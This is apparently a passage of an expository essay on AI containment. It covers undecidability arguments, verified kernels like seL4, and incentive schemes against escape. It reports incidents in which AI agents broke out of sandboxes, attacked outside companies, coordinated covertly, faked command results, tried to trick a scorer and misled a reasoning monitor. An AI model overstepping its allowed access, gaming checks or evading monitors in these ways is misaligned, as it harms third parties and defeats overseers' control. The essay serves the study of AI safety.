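3. HaltHarm does harm if T halts on I, and does no harm if T runs forever.
4. Ask the harm-checker about HaltHarm. Its answer also reveals whether T halts on I.
5. This works for every T and I, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

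If T is the search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, the harm-checker would have to settle a famous open question in mathematics to decide whether HaltHarm is dangerous.

The theorem is that no algorithm can always finish and correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can run any program, takes inputs of any complexity, and has at least one instruction that harms humans. They conclude that "the containment problem is incomputable", meaning no single algorithm solves every case.

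### What the theorem leaves open

That conclusion is much narrower than the paper's title. It rules out a method that works for every program, but developers can still prove things about particular programs. For example, Yampolskiy (2020) writes in *On Controllability of AI* that developers can verify a simple tic-tac-toe program from its source code.

The theorem also has little to do with superintelligence. An ordinary laptop can run any program if it has enough memory. So can a disciplined person with pencil and paper, according to a remark by Turing that Alfonseca and colleagues quote. No algorithm could predict everything such a person might do, but prisons still hold people. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that everyone uses smartphones without proof that the next app won't start a nuclear war. They reasonably doubt that people could be as relaxed about a superintelligence, but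 the theorem doesn't justify that doubt.

They also appeal to Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to any question about what a program computes, provided that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that containment depends on how a program computes as well as on its output. Two programs can produce the same output even if one of them writes a secret into memory and then erases it, leaking the secret to anyone watching the memory. Rice's theorem covers only the output, so Fox thinks it is still unknown whether an algorithm could decide if an arbitrary machine is contained. This is a fair objection to using Rice's theorem, but it weakens the HaltHarm argument less, because that argument doesn't rely on the theorem.

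### A checker that rejects what it cannot prove

An imperfect checker can still be useful if its only mistakes are rejecting safe programs. It can achieve this by approving only the programs it can prove safe and rejecting all others. Turing's result allows this because, as *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) explains, it doesn't rule out an algorithm that answers correctly for some programs.

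Suppose every program has the form "multiply a by b, and if the result is c, send the files out", where a and b are digits from 1 to 9 and c is a whole number from 1 to 100. There are 9 × 9 × 100 = 8,100 such programs. For each of the 81 choices of a and b, exactly one value of c makes the program send the files, so 81 programs are harmful and 8,019 are safe.

One cautious checker works out only whether the product is odd or even. It approves a program that multiplies 3 by 4 and sends the files only if the result is 35, because the product is even and 35 is odd. It rejects the same program with 36 in place of 35. That program is safe too, since 3 × 4 is 12, but the fact that the product is even isn't enough to rule out 36.

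| What the checker works out | Programs approved | Safe programs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 8,019 |
| Whether the product is odd or even | 4,050 | 3,969 |
| The last digit of the product | 7,290 | 729 |
| The whole product | 8,019 | 0 |

None of these checkers approves a harmful program, but the odd-or-even checker rejects 49 safe programs for every harmful one it stops, and the last-digit checker rejects nine. In this example, a checker can stop every harmful program without rejecting any safe ones, because multiplication always finishes. If programs can run any computation before they send the files, a checker that never approves a harmful program must reject infinitely many safe ones. If it rejected only a finite number, its developers could list those programs as exceptions and have the perfect checker that the theorem rules out.

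Developers can reduce the work of proving containment by writing programs that are easy to check. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building AI from operations already proved safe and making sure that it always stops. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), applies this to a neural network that reads a fixed number of bits and always finishes. In principle, someone could test every possible input, but 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ inputs, which is far too many.

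They therefore suggest a filter, in which a second program checks each output and substitutes a harmless one for any that fails. This guarantees that every output that gets through passes the check, but somebody still has to write a check that detects harm. The guarantee can also fail if developers run the network in a loop as an agent, because the program checks only one output at a time.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that checking an AI once doesn't cover what it becomes after it rewrites itself. He argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether the next change will keep a safe system safe. Operators could require proof that each change is safe before allowing it, but they would then reject some safe changes. He thinks both this requirement and boxing sacrifice usefulness.

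Alfonseca and colleagues expect the sacrifice to be too great. They say that formal verification (proving that a program has certain properties) works only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence that helps with epidemics or climate change would take the state of the world as its input. This is a better reason than the theorem to doubt that anyone could prove such an AI safe. But a box is supposed to work even if nobody has proved anything about the AI inside it.

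### Predicting harm and preventing it

A computer with no network connection can't send an email, whatever program it runs, and its owner doesn't have to predict whether the program will try. Suppose HaltHarm's harmful instruction is to email confidential files to a stranger. On this computer, the instruction will fail if the program ever reaches it, so nobody needs to know whether T halts.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the superintelligence has an instruction that harms humans, although the purpose of a box is to keep it from having one. They introduce the problem by imagining a perfect box in which experts test a superintelligence to decide whether to let it out. They show that the experts would have no general method of making that decision correctly. This is a problem for anyone who plans to release the AI, but it doesn't mean that the AI can get out by itself.

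They also define containment more strictly than most people who write about boxes. Their controller has to allow every harmless run as well as block every harmful one. The disconnected computer fails this test because it blocks harmless emails too. An operator willing to lose those emails doesn't need the controller that the theorem rules out.

The theorem becomes relevant again when the AI's output is used outside the box. If a boxed AI writes software for a hospital, the operators have to decide whether the software is safe to run there, and no general method will always give the right answer. They can use a cautious checker, run the software in its own box, or refuse to accept software from the AI.

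### A verified kernel

A box can work without anyone predicting the AI's behaviour, so it makes sense to verify the box instead of the AI. The best-known example of verified isolation is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart). Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts it at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. Its small size matters because the effort of verification grows with the square of the size of the specification, the formal description of what the system should do. The first proof covered 8,500 lines of code and took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

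Researchers proved that the kernel's code does exactly what its specification describes. They also proved that, under this specification, a program can't change another program's data, interfere with its resources or learn its information without authorisation. Separate tools check that the compiler preserved the code's meaning when translating it into machine instructions. Computers check the proofs, so the result doesn't depend on a human reader spotting every mistake.

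These proofs cover any program that runs on top of the kernel, including one that nobody understands. An AI that rewrites itself is still a program running on the kernel, so Gumbau Mezquita's worry about self-modification doesn't apply to the box. Operators could put the AI in one compartment and the network software in another, connected only by a filter. If the proofs' assumptions hold, the AI can't send anything to the network except through the filter, however intelligent it is.

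The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that since 2009 nobody has found verified code that failed to match its specification. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. The Foundation promotes seL4, but the code and proofs are public, so outsiders can check them.

Installing seL4 would not be enough to box a large modern AI. Its proofs currently cover the kernel only on a single processor core, while large models run on many chips. The kernel also provides no file system or networking, so engineers have to build those on top and decide how much of them to verify.

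### What stays outside the proof

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them. One is that the hardware works as described and that nobody has tampered with it. If the hardware misbehaves, Heiser writes, "all bets are off". Another is that any device with direct access to memory behaves properly or is absent. This matters for AI because the accelerator chips that run large models normally have such access. The researchers also assumed, without proof, that about 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct.

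These assumptions have sometimes been false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes fixes for two flaws that affected even verified versions of the kernel, because the flaws were in operations the proof had assumed to be correct. Developers audited more of the code outside the proofs for the next release, and the Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting several of the problems.

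The proof that information doesn't leak applies only to channels in the researchers' model of the machine. It covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, and how long an operation takes can reveal information. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes work to extend the proofs to timing. Even a proof that covered timing would miss radio signals and other unplanned physical channels unless the model included them.

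People also have to set the system up correctly. If an administrator gives the AI permission to use the network, even a flawless kernel will allow it. seL4 has a verified tool that sets permissions from a written description, but a person still has to write that description correctly, and a gatekeeper who changes it later can undo the isolation.

The specification itself may be wrong or incomplete. Heiser points out that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect of it, because the expectations are informal. Suppose the specification allows the AI to send text to an operator's screen and nowhere else. The kernel can enforce this rule perfectly while the AI uses the text to persuade the operator to release the AI.

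Even with these gaps, verification greatly reduces what operators have to take on trust. They can concentrate on a short list of assumptions instead of looking for mistakes in thousands of lines of code. A more capable AI can't make a valid proof invalid, but it may be better than its operators at finding a false assumption.

### Testing a box on weaker systems

Operators can test a proof's assumptions and the parts of the box that nobody has verified, but a box that has contained many weaker systems may still fail to contain a stronger one. At a hacker convention in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited people to take over a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded. This is good evidence that the drone was secure against the people who tried, but a more capable attacker might have found a way in.

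Suppose a box holds through 3,000 serious attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, and that chance were 1 in 1,000, the box would hold through all of them only about 5% of the time:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the chance is lower than that for similar attempts by similar systems. They have learned much less about a system that can try something the tested systems couldn't think of. Testing the stronger system itself would give more direct evidence, but if the box fails, the AI escapes. Yampolskiy makes a related point about control in general, that people may get several tries at the easier problems but only one at the hardest.

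Gumbau Mezquita constructs an extreme case in which a system changes after every round of tests so that it always passes the current tests and fails just beyond them. The example shows that it is logically possible for a system to pass every test in a finite set and still fail in a way the testers never see. He doesn't claim that this is likely to happen by accident.

The best reply combines proof with gradual testing. If a proof is valid and its assumptions are true, the AI's strength doesn't matter. As Fox argues, even a highly intelligent machine can't break the laws of physics or compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't, given enough time and memory. Tests then need to cover only the assumptions and the unverified parts. Testers can make up for some of the difference in ability by giving a weaker system, or human experts, advantages that the boxed AI won't have, such as the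 complete design of the box. If developers also increase the AI's ability in small steps and repeat the tests each time, the box never has to hold something much stronger than what it has already held.

Gradual testing works only if the steps in capability are small and the systems under test try as hard as they can to get out. A system that could escape but holds back makes the box seem more secure than it is. Gradual testing is a reasonable way to prepare for an AI slightly more capable than the last one, but it is a poor basis for trusting a box with a superintelligence, because nobody knows how large an advantage the testers would need to make up for the difference in capability.

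## How containment has held in practice

A tight box protects people only if developers use it, but it can make an AI much less useful. Early work described a sealed machine that answered typed questions and needed very little access to the outside. An AI that repairs software or handles a company's email needs files, tools and a network. If rival developers sell such systems, each has a reason to loosen its box before the others do.

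### What access is worth

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), the company would have refused a year earlier to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access had since become routine, and Anthropic's programmers were more productive with it.

Anthropic separates the chance that an agent fails from the damage a failure could do, which it calls the blast radius. It thinks better training and safeguards have made failure less likely, but that the possible damage keeps growing as agents gain ability and access. Suppose training cuts the chance of a destructive mistake from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 2,000, while wider access makes each mistake ten times as damaging. The expected damage per task is then five times what it was. Anthropic accepts some of this risk because not using capable agents also has growing drawbacks,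 and it tries to limit the damage with containment. In April 2026 it held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the possible damage too great.

This supports the claim that isolation makes an AI less useful, but it doesn't show a developer loosening a box because a competitor had. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls for the whole field to guard against "race-to-the-bottom dynamics". It is plausible to infer that competitors push each other towards weaker boxes, but this is less well documented than the pressure to loosen a box to make the AI more useful.

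Anthropic's chat service runs code in a temporary container on the company's servers, where Claude can't reach the user's files. This limits both the damage and the work Claude can do. Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, runs on the user's machine and at first asked permission before changing files, running commands or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Most may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but Anthropic found that users paid less attention as the requests piled up. It then added a sandbox that blocks the network by default and lets Claude work freely inside. Permission requests fell by 84%, so in this case a firmer boundary made the product easier to use.

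Isolation caused more trouble with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Anthropic first ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the part that decides what to do outside and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic says this made little difference to security. The stronger isolation also made monitoring harder, because the virtual machine prevented customers' security software from seeing what the agent was doing.

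Anthropic draws three main principles from this experience:

- Limit what the agent can reach first, and then work on how the model behaves.
- Use stronger isolation for users who can't judge what the agent is about to do.
- Be wary of home-made components, because the standard ones held while Anthropic's own additions failed.

In one of those failures, hidden instructions in a file led Claude to send a user's files to an attacker through an address the sandbox approved. Anthropic now thinks of approving an address as giving an agent access to every function it can reach through that address.

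### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a box that the company had intended to be closed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, without internet access or permission to communicate with each other, but they shared an internal service for installing software. OpenAI ran the tests without all the safeguards it uses in its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

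The barrier failed because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the shared service to reach the internet. They also used the service as a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

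The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

The human response failed too. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. The people who investigated an outage of the shared service in early July didn't know how serious this was. They fixed one of the flaws and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were communicating again the next day. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other warnings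 that OpenAI missed or didn't act on.

OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

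OpenAI paused some training, isolated the main model involved and began strengthening its sandboxes. With its new network controls, breaking into one component shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After an alert of the most severe kind, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

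These repairs didn't end the problem. In late September, OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after an agent reached an outside chatbot through a route that should have been closed (Green, 2026, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*).

### What the agents wanted

The attack began with tasks that agents couldn't solve. An estimated 30–40% of the ExploitGym targets are impossible to exploit in the required way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22%, yet those made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

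Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and believed the scorer would check how they got each flag. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

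| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI's scorer didn't check how agents had obtained the flags. The agents could have submitted the flags days earlier, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They didn't have time to check the counts above carefully. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had carried out about 5% of the activity. The counts are therefore rough, but the messages on the board also show agents spending days on ways to deceive the scorer.

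Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack took part. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that told a human about the misconduct, and at most six that considered it.

### Connections left open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In these tests, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

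| Model | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took passwords and user data from a real company and deleted records | Continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Decided that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into a company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually stopped |

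A later review by Anthropic found a fourth incident that the first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Nobody noticed any of these incidents while they were happening. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the time of its first report hadn't detected them either. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught them.

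Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that view. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model was more willing to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing the task. In a simulated version of its case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

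Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside partners' tests of unreleased models, and Nolan (2026) reported that it also paused some training for several weeks. Anthropic now wants testers to check the isolation before every test, make sure each task has a solution, and tell the model which systems it may touch. It also wants software to monitor each run and stop it if the model goes beyond those limits.

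On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own security tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this wasn't an escape, but the model exceeded the limits on what it was allowed to do online. When a test needs the internet, Anthropic now works out with outside evaluators whether they can reliably detect and stop unauthorised actions.

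Of these cases, OpenAI's is the only one in which agents broke through isolation that was actually in place. The Claude models in Anthropic's tests used a connection that someone had left open by mistake.

### How the predictions fared

OpenAI's message board was a storage channel in Lampson's sense. OpenAI's container also didn't meet two of Babcock and colleagues' requirements, because it didn't reliably keep simultaneous experiments apart or protect its logs. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained command results that agents had faked. All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

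The shared service was also the kind of common cause that weakens layered defences, since the agents used it both to reach the internet and to contact each other. The other failures were fairly ordinary. People left a connection open, didn't pass on a warning and restarted tests before they understood what had gone wrong. These failures were predictable without a theory of superintelligence, and the agents didn't need radio signals or other exotic channels.

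None of these agents got out by persuading a human gatekeeper. But one of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". When Anthropic tried new monitoring software on the Mythos 5 records, the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, so it missed the attack. A monitor that reads an AI's reasoning can therefore be misled by it, as a human gatekeeper can, even if the AI isn't trying to persuade the monitor.

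Keeping the AI ignorant also had a drawback that supporters of the approach had not emphasised. Claude had false information about its surroundings, which gave it a reason to treat real companies as part of an exercise. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

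The agents' behaviour fits part of the argument from instrumental goals. OpenAI's agents collected passwords and access to computers because these might help with their tasks, often without a clear plan for using them. There is little sign that they valued freedom for its own sake, and in its own cases Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. Some of OpenAI's agents crashed or ended their own runs to get information for other agents, which is hard to explain as self-preservation or an attempt to improve their own scores. OpenAI suspects that their habit of communicating without permission came from training in which agents worked together.

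An agent can leave its box just to get a better result on a task, and it can be wrong about whether leaving will help. OpenAI's agents didn't know that they had nothing to gain from attacking Hugging Face.

### Whether better sandboxes would be enough

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, addressed this question in his September essay, which he described as mostly an attempt to referee other people's arguments. The incidents partly support both sides.

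Better sandboxing would have prevented much of the harm. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. OpenAI did sandbox its tests, but it connected many sandboxes to the same service and resumed testing without understanding the first breach. Green adds that OpenAI rebuilt the service without fixing a flaw in the underlying operating system that had been public for weeks. These failures are poor evidence about how a well-run sandbox would perform. Sandboxing also differs from training in that it doesn't depend on the model's goals.

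The box has to withstand an AI that is good at breaking into computers. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident, but the agents still found flaws that nobody knew about. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) reports a tester's conclusion, from work with GPT-5.6-Cyber, that an off-the-shelf virtual machine "is not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". That is a good reason to build stronger boxes, perhaps with a verified kernel, but it doesn't show that every possible box would fail.

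A stronger sandbox doesn't help if the agent misuses access it is supposed to have. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of an agent with access to a gym's booking system but no limit on whose reservation it could act on. A sandbox can control whether the agent reaches the system, but the operators also need rules about what it may do there. The UK AI Security Institute's case raises the same problem on the open internet.

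Messages between agents are even harder to control. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that OpenAI's agents influenced each other even though they ran in separate sandboxes. Personal agents that read email and shared documents could do the same. He thinks they have the ingredients of a worm, a harmful program that spreads from computer to computer. This could happen even if every sandbox worked as designed, because reading those messages is part of each agent's job.

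Both companies now say they also have to change how their models behave. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. After the incident, the company found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software could make its agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. But tens of thousands of agents ran in the July tests. If one in ten of 30,000 agents would otherwise have attacked, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about 30 attackers.

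The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had also documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

For tests that need no network, a well-run, closely monitored sandbox may be enough for now, as long as developers keep strengthening it as models improve. It can't be enough for agents deployed to send messages, change records or spend money, because they can do harm through the access they need for those jobs.

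## Making escape not worth the attempt

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected the attack to help with their tasks. If they had known it wouldn't, most would have lost their main reason to take part, however weak their sandbox was. Some designers have tried to ensure that an AI knows it has nothing to gain by leaving its box.

### When an attempt pays

A self-defeating incentive is an arrangement of rewards or goals under which a successful escape gains the AI nothing or ends its activity. To see how it differs from other methods, suppose that an AI chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, and let p be its own estimate of the chance that an escape attempt would succeed. It will make the attempt if

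p × F + (1 − p) × C > S,

where F is the value it places on freedom, C the value it places on capture, and S the value it places on staying in the box.

Suppose staying is worth 10 to an AI, capture 0 and freedom 1,000. An escape attempt that succeeds with probability p is then worth 1,000p, which is better than staying once p exceeds 1%. If freedom is also worth only 10, an attempt is worth 10p, which is never more than the value of staying.

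Other ways of discouraging escape change different terms:

| Method | Staying | Capture | Freedom | An attempt pays if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary box | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Stronger wall | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 1%, but p is lower |
| Threat | 10 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 50.5% |
| Bribe | 500 | 0 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Self-defeating incentive | 10 | 0 | 10 | Never |

Good values don't fit neatly into the table, because they also change what the AI would do if it escaped. An AI that cares about people might leave its box and harm nobody. A self-defeating incentive is meant to contain an AI that doesn't care about people at all, but such an AI could still give harmful answers from inside the box.

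Designers became interested in removing the gain from escape because walls get weaker as AI improves. Suppose a strong wall holds p to 0.1%, and each new model is three times as likely as the last to get through it. The third new model has a 2.7% chance, well above the 1% at which an attempt becomes worthwhile. The operators can keep building better walls, but they need a good estimate of p to know when a wall is no longer strong enough. If freedom is worth no more to the AI than staying, they don't need to know p. They also don't have to list every channel out of the box, which Lampson doubted anyone could do.

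Whether a small mistake about the AI's values matters depends on what the AI loses if it is caught. Suppose staying in the box is worth 10 to the AI, and freedom turns out to be worth 11 instead of 10. If being caught leaves the AI with nothing, an attempt is worthwhile only when p, its chance of success, is above about 91%. If the operators simply put it back in its box, being caught is also worth 10, so any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile.

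The value of staying can also change. An AI that expects its operators to delete it tomorrow may see no value in staying, so it has little to lose by trying to escape. One that expects a better chance to escape next year has a reason to wait, so its good behaviour today doesn't show that the incentive is working.

Although the threat in the table looks as effective as the bribe, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that people should be very wary of threatening AIs. He thinks some AIs may be beings whose welfare matters, and finds it especially disturbing to create such beings and then threaten them, particularly if they can't refuse the work. He also fears a world in which powerful agents carry out threats against each other, because they would be using their abilities to make things worse for someone even when this served no other purpose. He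 doesn't count retraining an AI after bad behaviour as a threat, as long as the main reason isn't to frighten it.

### An AI that isn't sure of winning

Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals is most worrying for an AI that can be confident of overpowering people. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AIs that might succeed but can't be sure. He argued that their weakness makes a rebellion less likely to succeed and gives them less reason to start one, because if they failed, they could lose what they would get by cooperating.

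For example, suppose an AI has a 40% chance of escaping if it tries, and it values freedom at 1,000, staying at 500 and capture at 0. An attempt is worth 400 on average, which is less than staying, so the AI won't try. Judging the danger only by how often an attempt would succeed therefore overstates it when the AI has a good alternative.

Shulman thought that if developers can't make AI robustly safe, they could still reduce the risk by building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. He also suggested that people credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. Both proposals would reduce how much an AI gains by escaping instead of staying.

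How well this works depends on how much the AI values additional resources. Suppose one AI values having its own computer cluster at 990 and having everything in the world, including the cluster, at 1,000. If people give it the cluster, it has reason to rebel only if it is more than 99% sure of winning. Another AI also values everything at 1,000, but values resources in proportion to their quantity. If the same cluster is a millionth of the world's resources, it is worth only 0.001 to this AI, so the gift barely affects its decision. Shulman's first proposal therefore requires developers to have some control over what an AI wants, and achieving that control is much of the difficulty of making AI safe.

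### Bostrom's reward tokens

One incentive method Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* is to place the AI in a society that punishes bad behaviour, as human societies do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, mentions a similar argument by the economist Robin Hanson. He thinks people trust their neighbours because they live under the same institutions, not because they are confident they share values, and that AIs could keep the peace in the same way.

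In such a society, freedom and capture may both be worth less, because an escaped AI still has to deal with everyone else. This deterrent stops working if one AI becomes powerful enough to ignore the others.

Bostrom's more detailed proposal is to give the AI the final goal of receiving reward tokens, which are secret cryptographic keys that it isn't supposed to be able to work out for itself. The operators create these number sequences before they build the AI, store them securely, and hand them out as rewards. If the AI tries to take the tokens, the operators destroy them.

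The AI's utility has a maximum, which we can set at 100. According to the passage that IEET reproduces, the first token would supply 99% of the maximum, the second 99% of the remainder, and so on. The tokens are therefore worth 99, 0.99, 0.0099 and so on, with each worth far more than all the later ones together.

Bostrom supposed that the AI always sees at least a 2% risk of losing the next token if it defects, meaning that it does anything other than its best for its operators, and less than a 1% risk if it cooperates. Before the first token, cooperating is then worth more than

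0.99 × 99 = 98.01

from that token alone, while defecting is worth at most

0.98 × 99 = 97.02.

Defecting could make up the difference only by raising the AI's chance of getting later tokens. Those tokens are worth only 1 in total, so defecting would have to raise that chance from almost zero to near certainty.

The scheme's regular payments raise the value of staying to about 99, and its maximum limits the value of freedom to 100. If the operators destroy the tokens in time, freedom is worth nothing. But the calculation depends on the difference between a 1% risk and a 2% risk. That difference disappears if the AI can defect unnoticed, so the operators still need good monitoring.

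A related method makes the AI discount future rewards steeply, so that a long plan isn't worth the immediate risk of detection. Suppose a reward loses half its value with each day's delay. Freedom that would be worth 1,000 in ten days is worth slightly less than 1 now, so the AI wouldn't give up a reward of 10 today to get it. The method does little to discourage a plan that takes an hour.

Bostrom himself doubted that tokens would be enough. The AI might distrust the people who hold them, or worry that they will make a mistake, become incapacitated or lose power to someone else. It might then take dangerous precautions to protect its supply of tokens. The operators might also be unable to tell whether the AI's work is good for them, and so might reward it for doing harm. Bostrom also worried that the AI might not be sure whether it lives in a simulation.

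### An AI that suspects a simulation

Bostrom thought this uncertainty could also help people control an AI. In anthropic capture, as the EA Forum describes it, an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. The name comes from anthropic reasoning, which is about what an observer should infer from its own existence and situation, and is unrelated to the company Anthropic.

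The AI doesn't have to think a simulation is likely. Suppose it is certain that it could escape if its world is real, and that freedom would be worth 1,000 and staying 10. It also expects that any simulators would give 100,000 to an AI that stays and nothing to one that leaves. If q is the probability it assigns to being in a simulation, it will stay if

q × 100,000 + (1 − q) × 10 > (1 − q) × 1,000.

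This is true whenever q is above about 1%. The possible reward raises the expected value of staying, and the chance that the outside world isn't real lowers the expected value of escaping, so the operators don't need to build a barrier or actually give a reward.

But the AI has to guess what the simulators would reward, and it has very little evidence. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that an AI might suspect a superintelligence is simulating it and still have no idea what to do about it. Worse, Carlsmith mentions the possibility that an AI with very short-term goals joins a takeover attempt because it might be in a simulation that rewards this. If the AI thinks simulators are as likely to reward escaping as staying, the two possibilities cancel out.

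The recent incidents also give some reason to doubt that anthropic capture would work. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems after deciding that it was in a simulation. The model thought it was in an artificial test, which isn't quite what Bostrom had in mind, but its suspicion didn't restrain it. Anthropic capture works only if the AI believes the simulators are judging its behaviour and cares about the result. Operators can't easily arrange either, so anthropic capture might make an AI more cautious but is a poor basis for a containment plan.

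### Paying an AI to cooperate

Operators could make staying more attractive by offering the AI a deal. A 2025 Redwood Research proposal for such deals concerns early schemers, which are AIs that secretly work against their developers but are still too weak to have more than about a 1% chance of taking control.

Such an AI has poor alternatives. It probably can't win by itself, and its developers will soon replace it with a more capable model that may have quite different goals. It might therefore accept an arrangement like this:

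1. The developer donates money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, because the AI isn't a legal person and can't enforce a contract itself.
2. The AI agrees to reveal how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, report the security flaws it knows about, and not try to take over.
3. The developer trains the AI on documents about the deal, so that it knows about the agreement in other conversations.
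4. The foundation keeps most of the money invested until people have better tools for finding out whether the AI kept its word.
5. If it did, the AI can decide how to spend the money, as long as the use isn't harmful.

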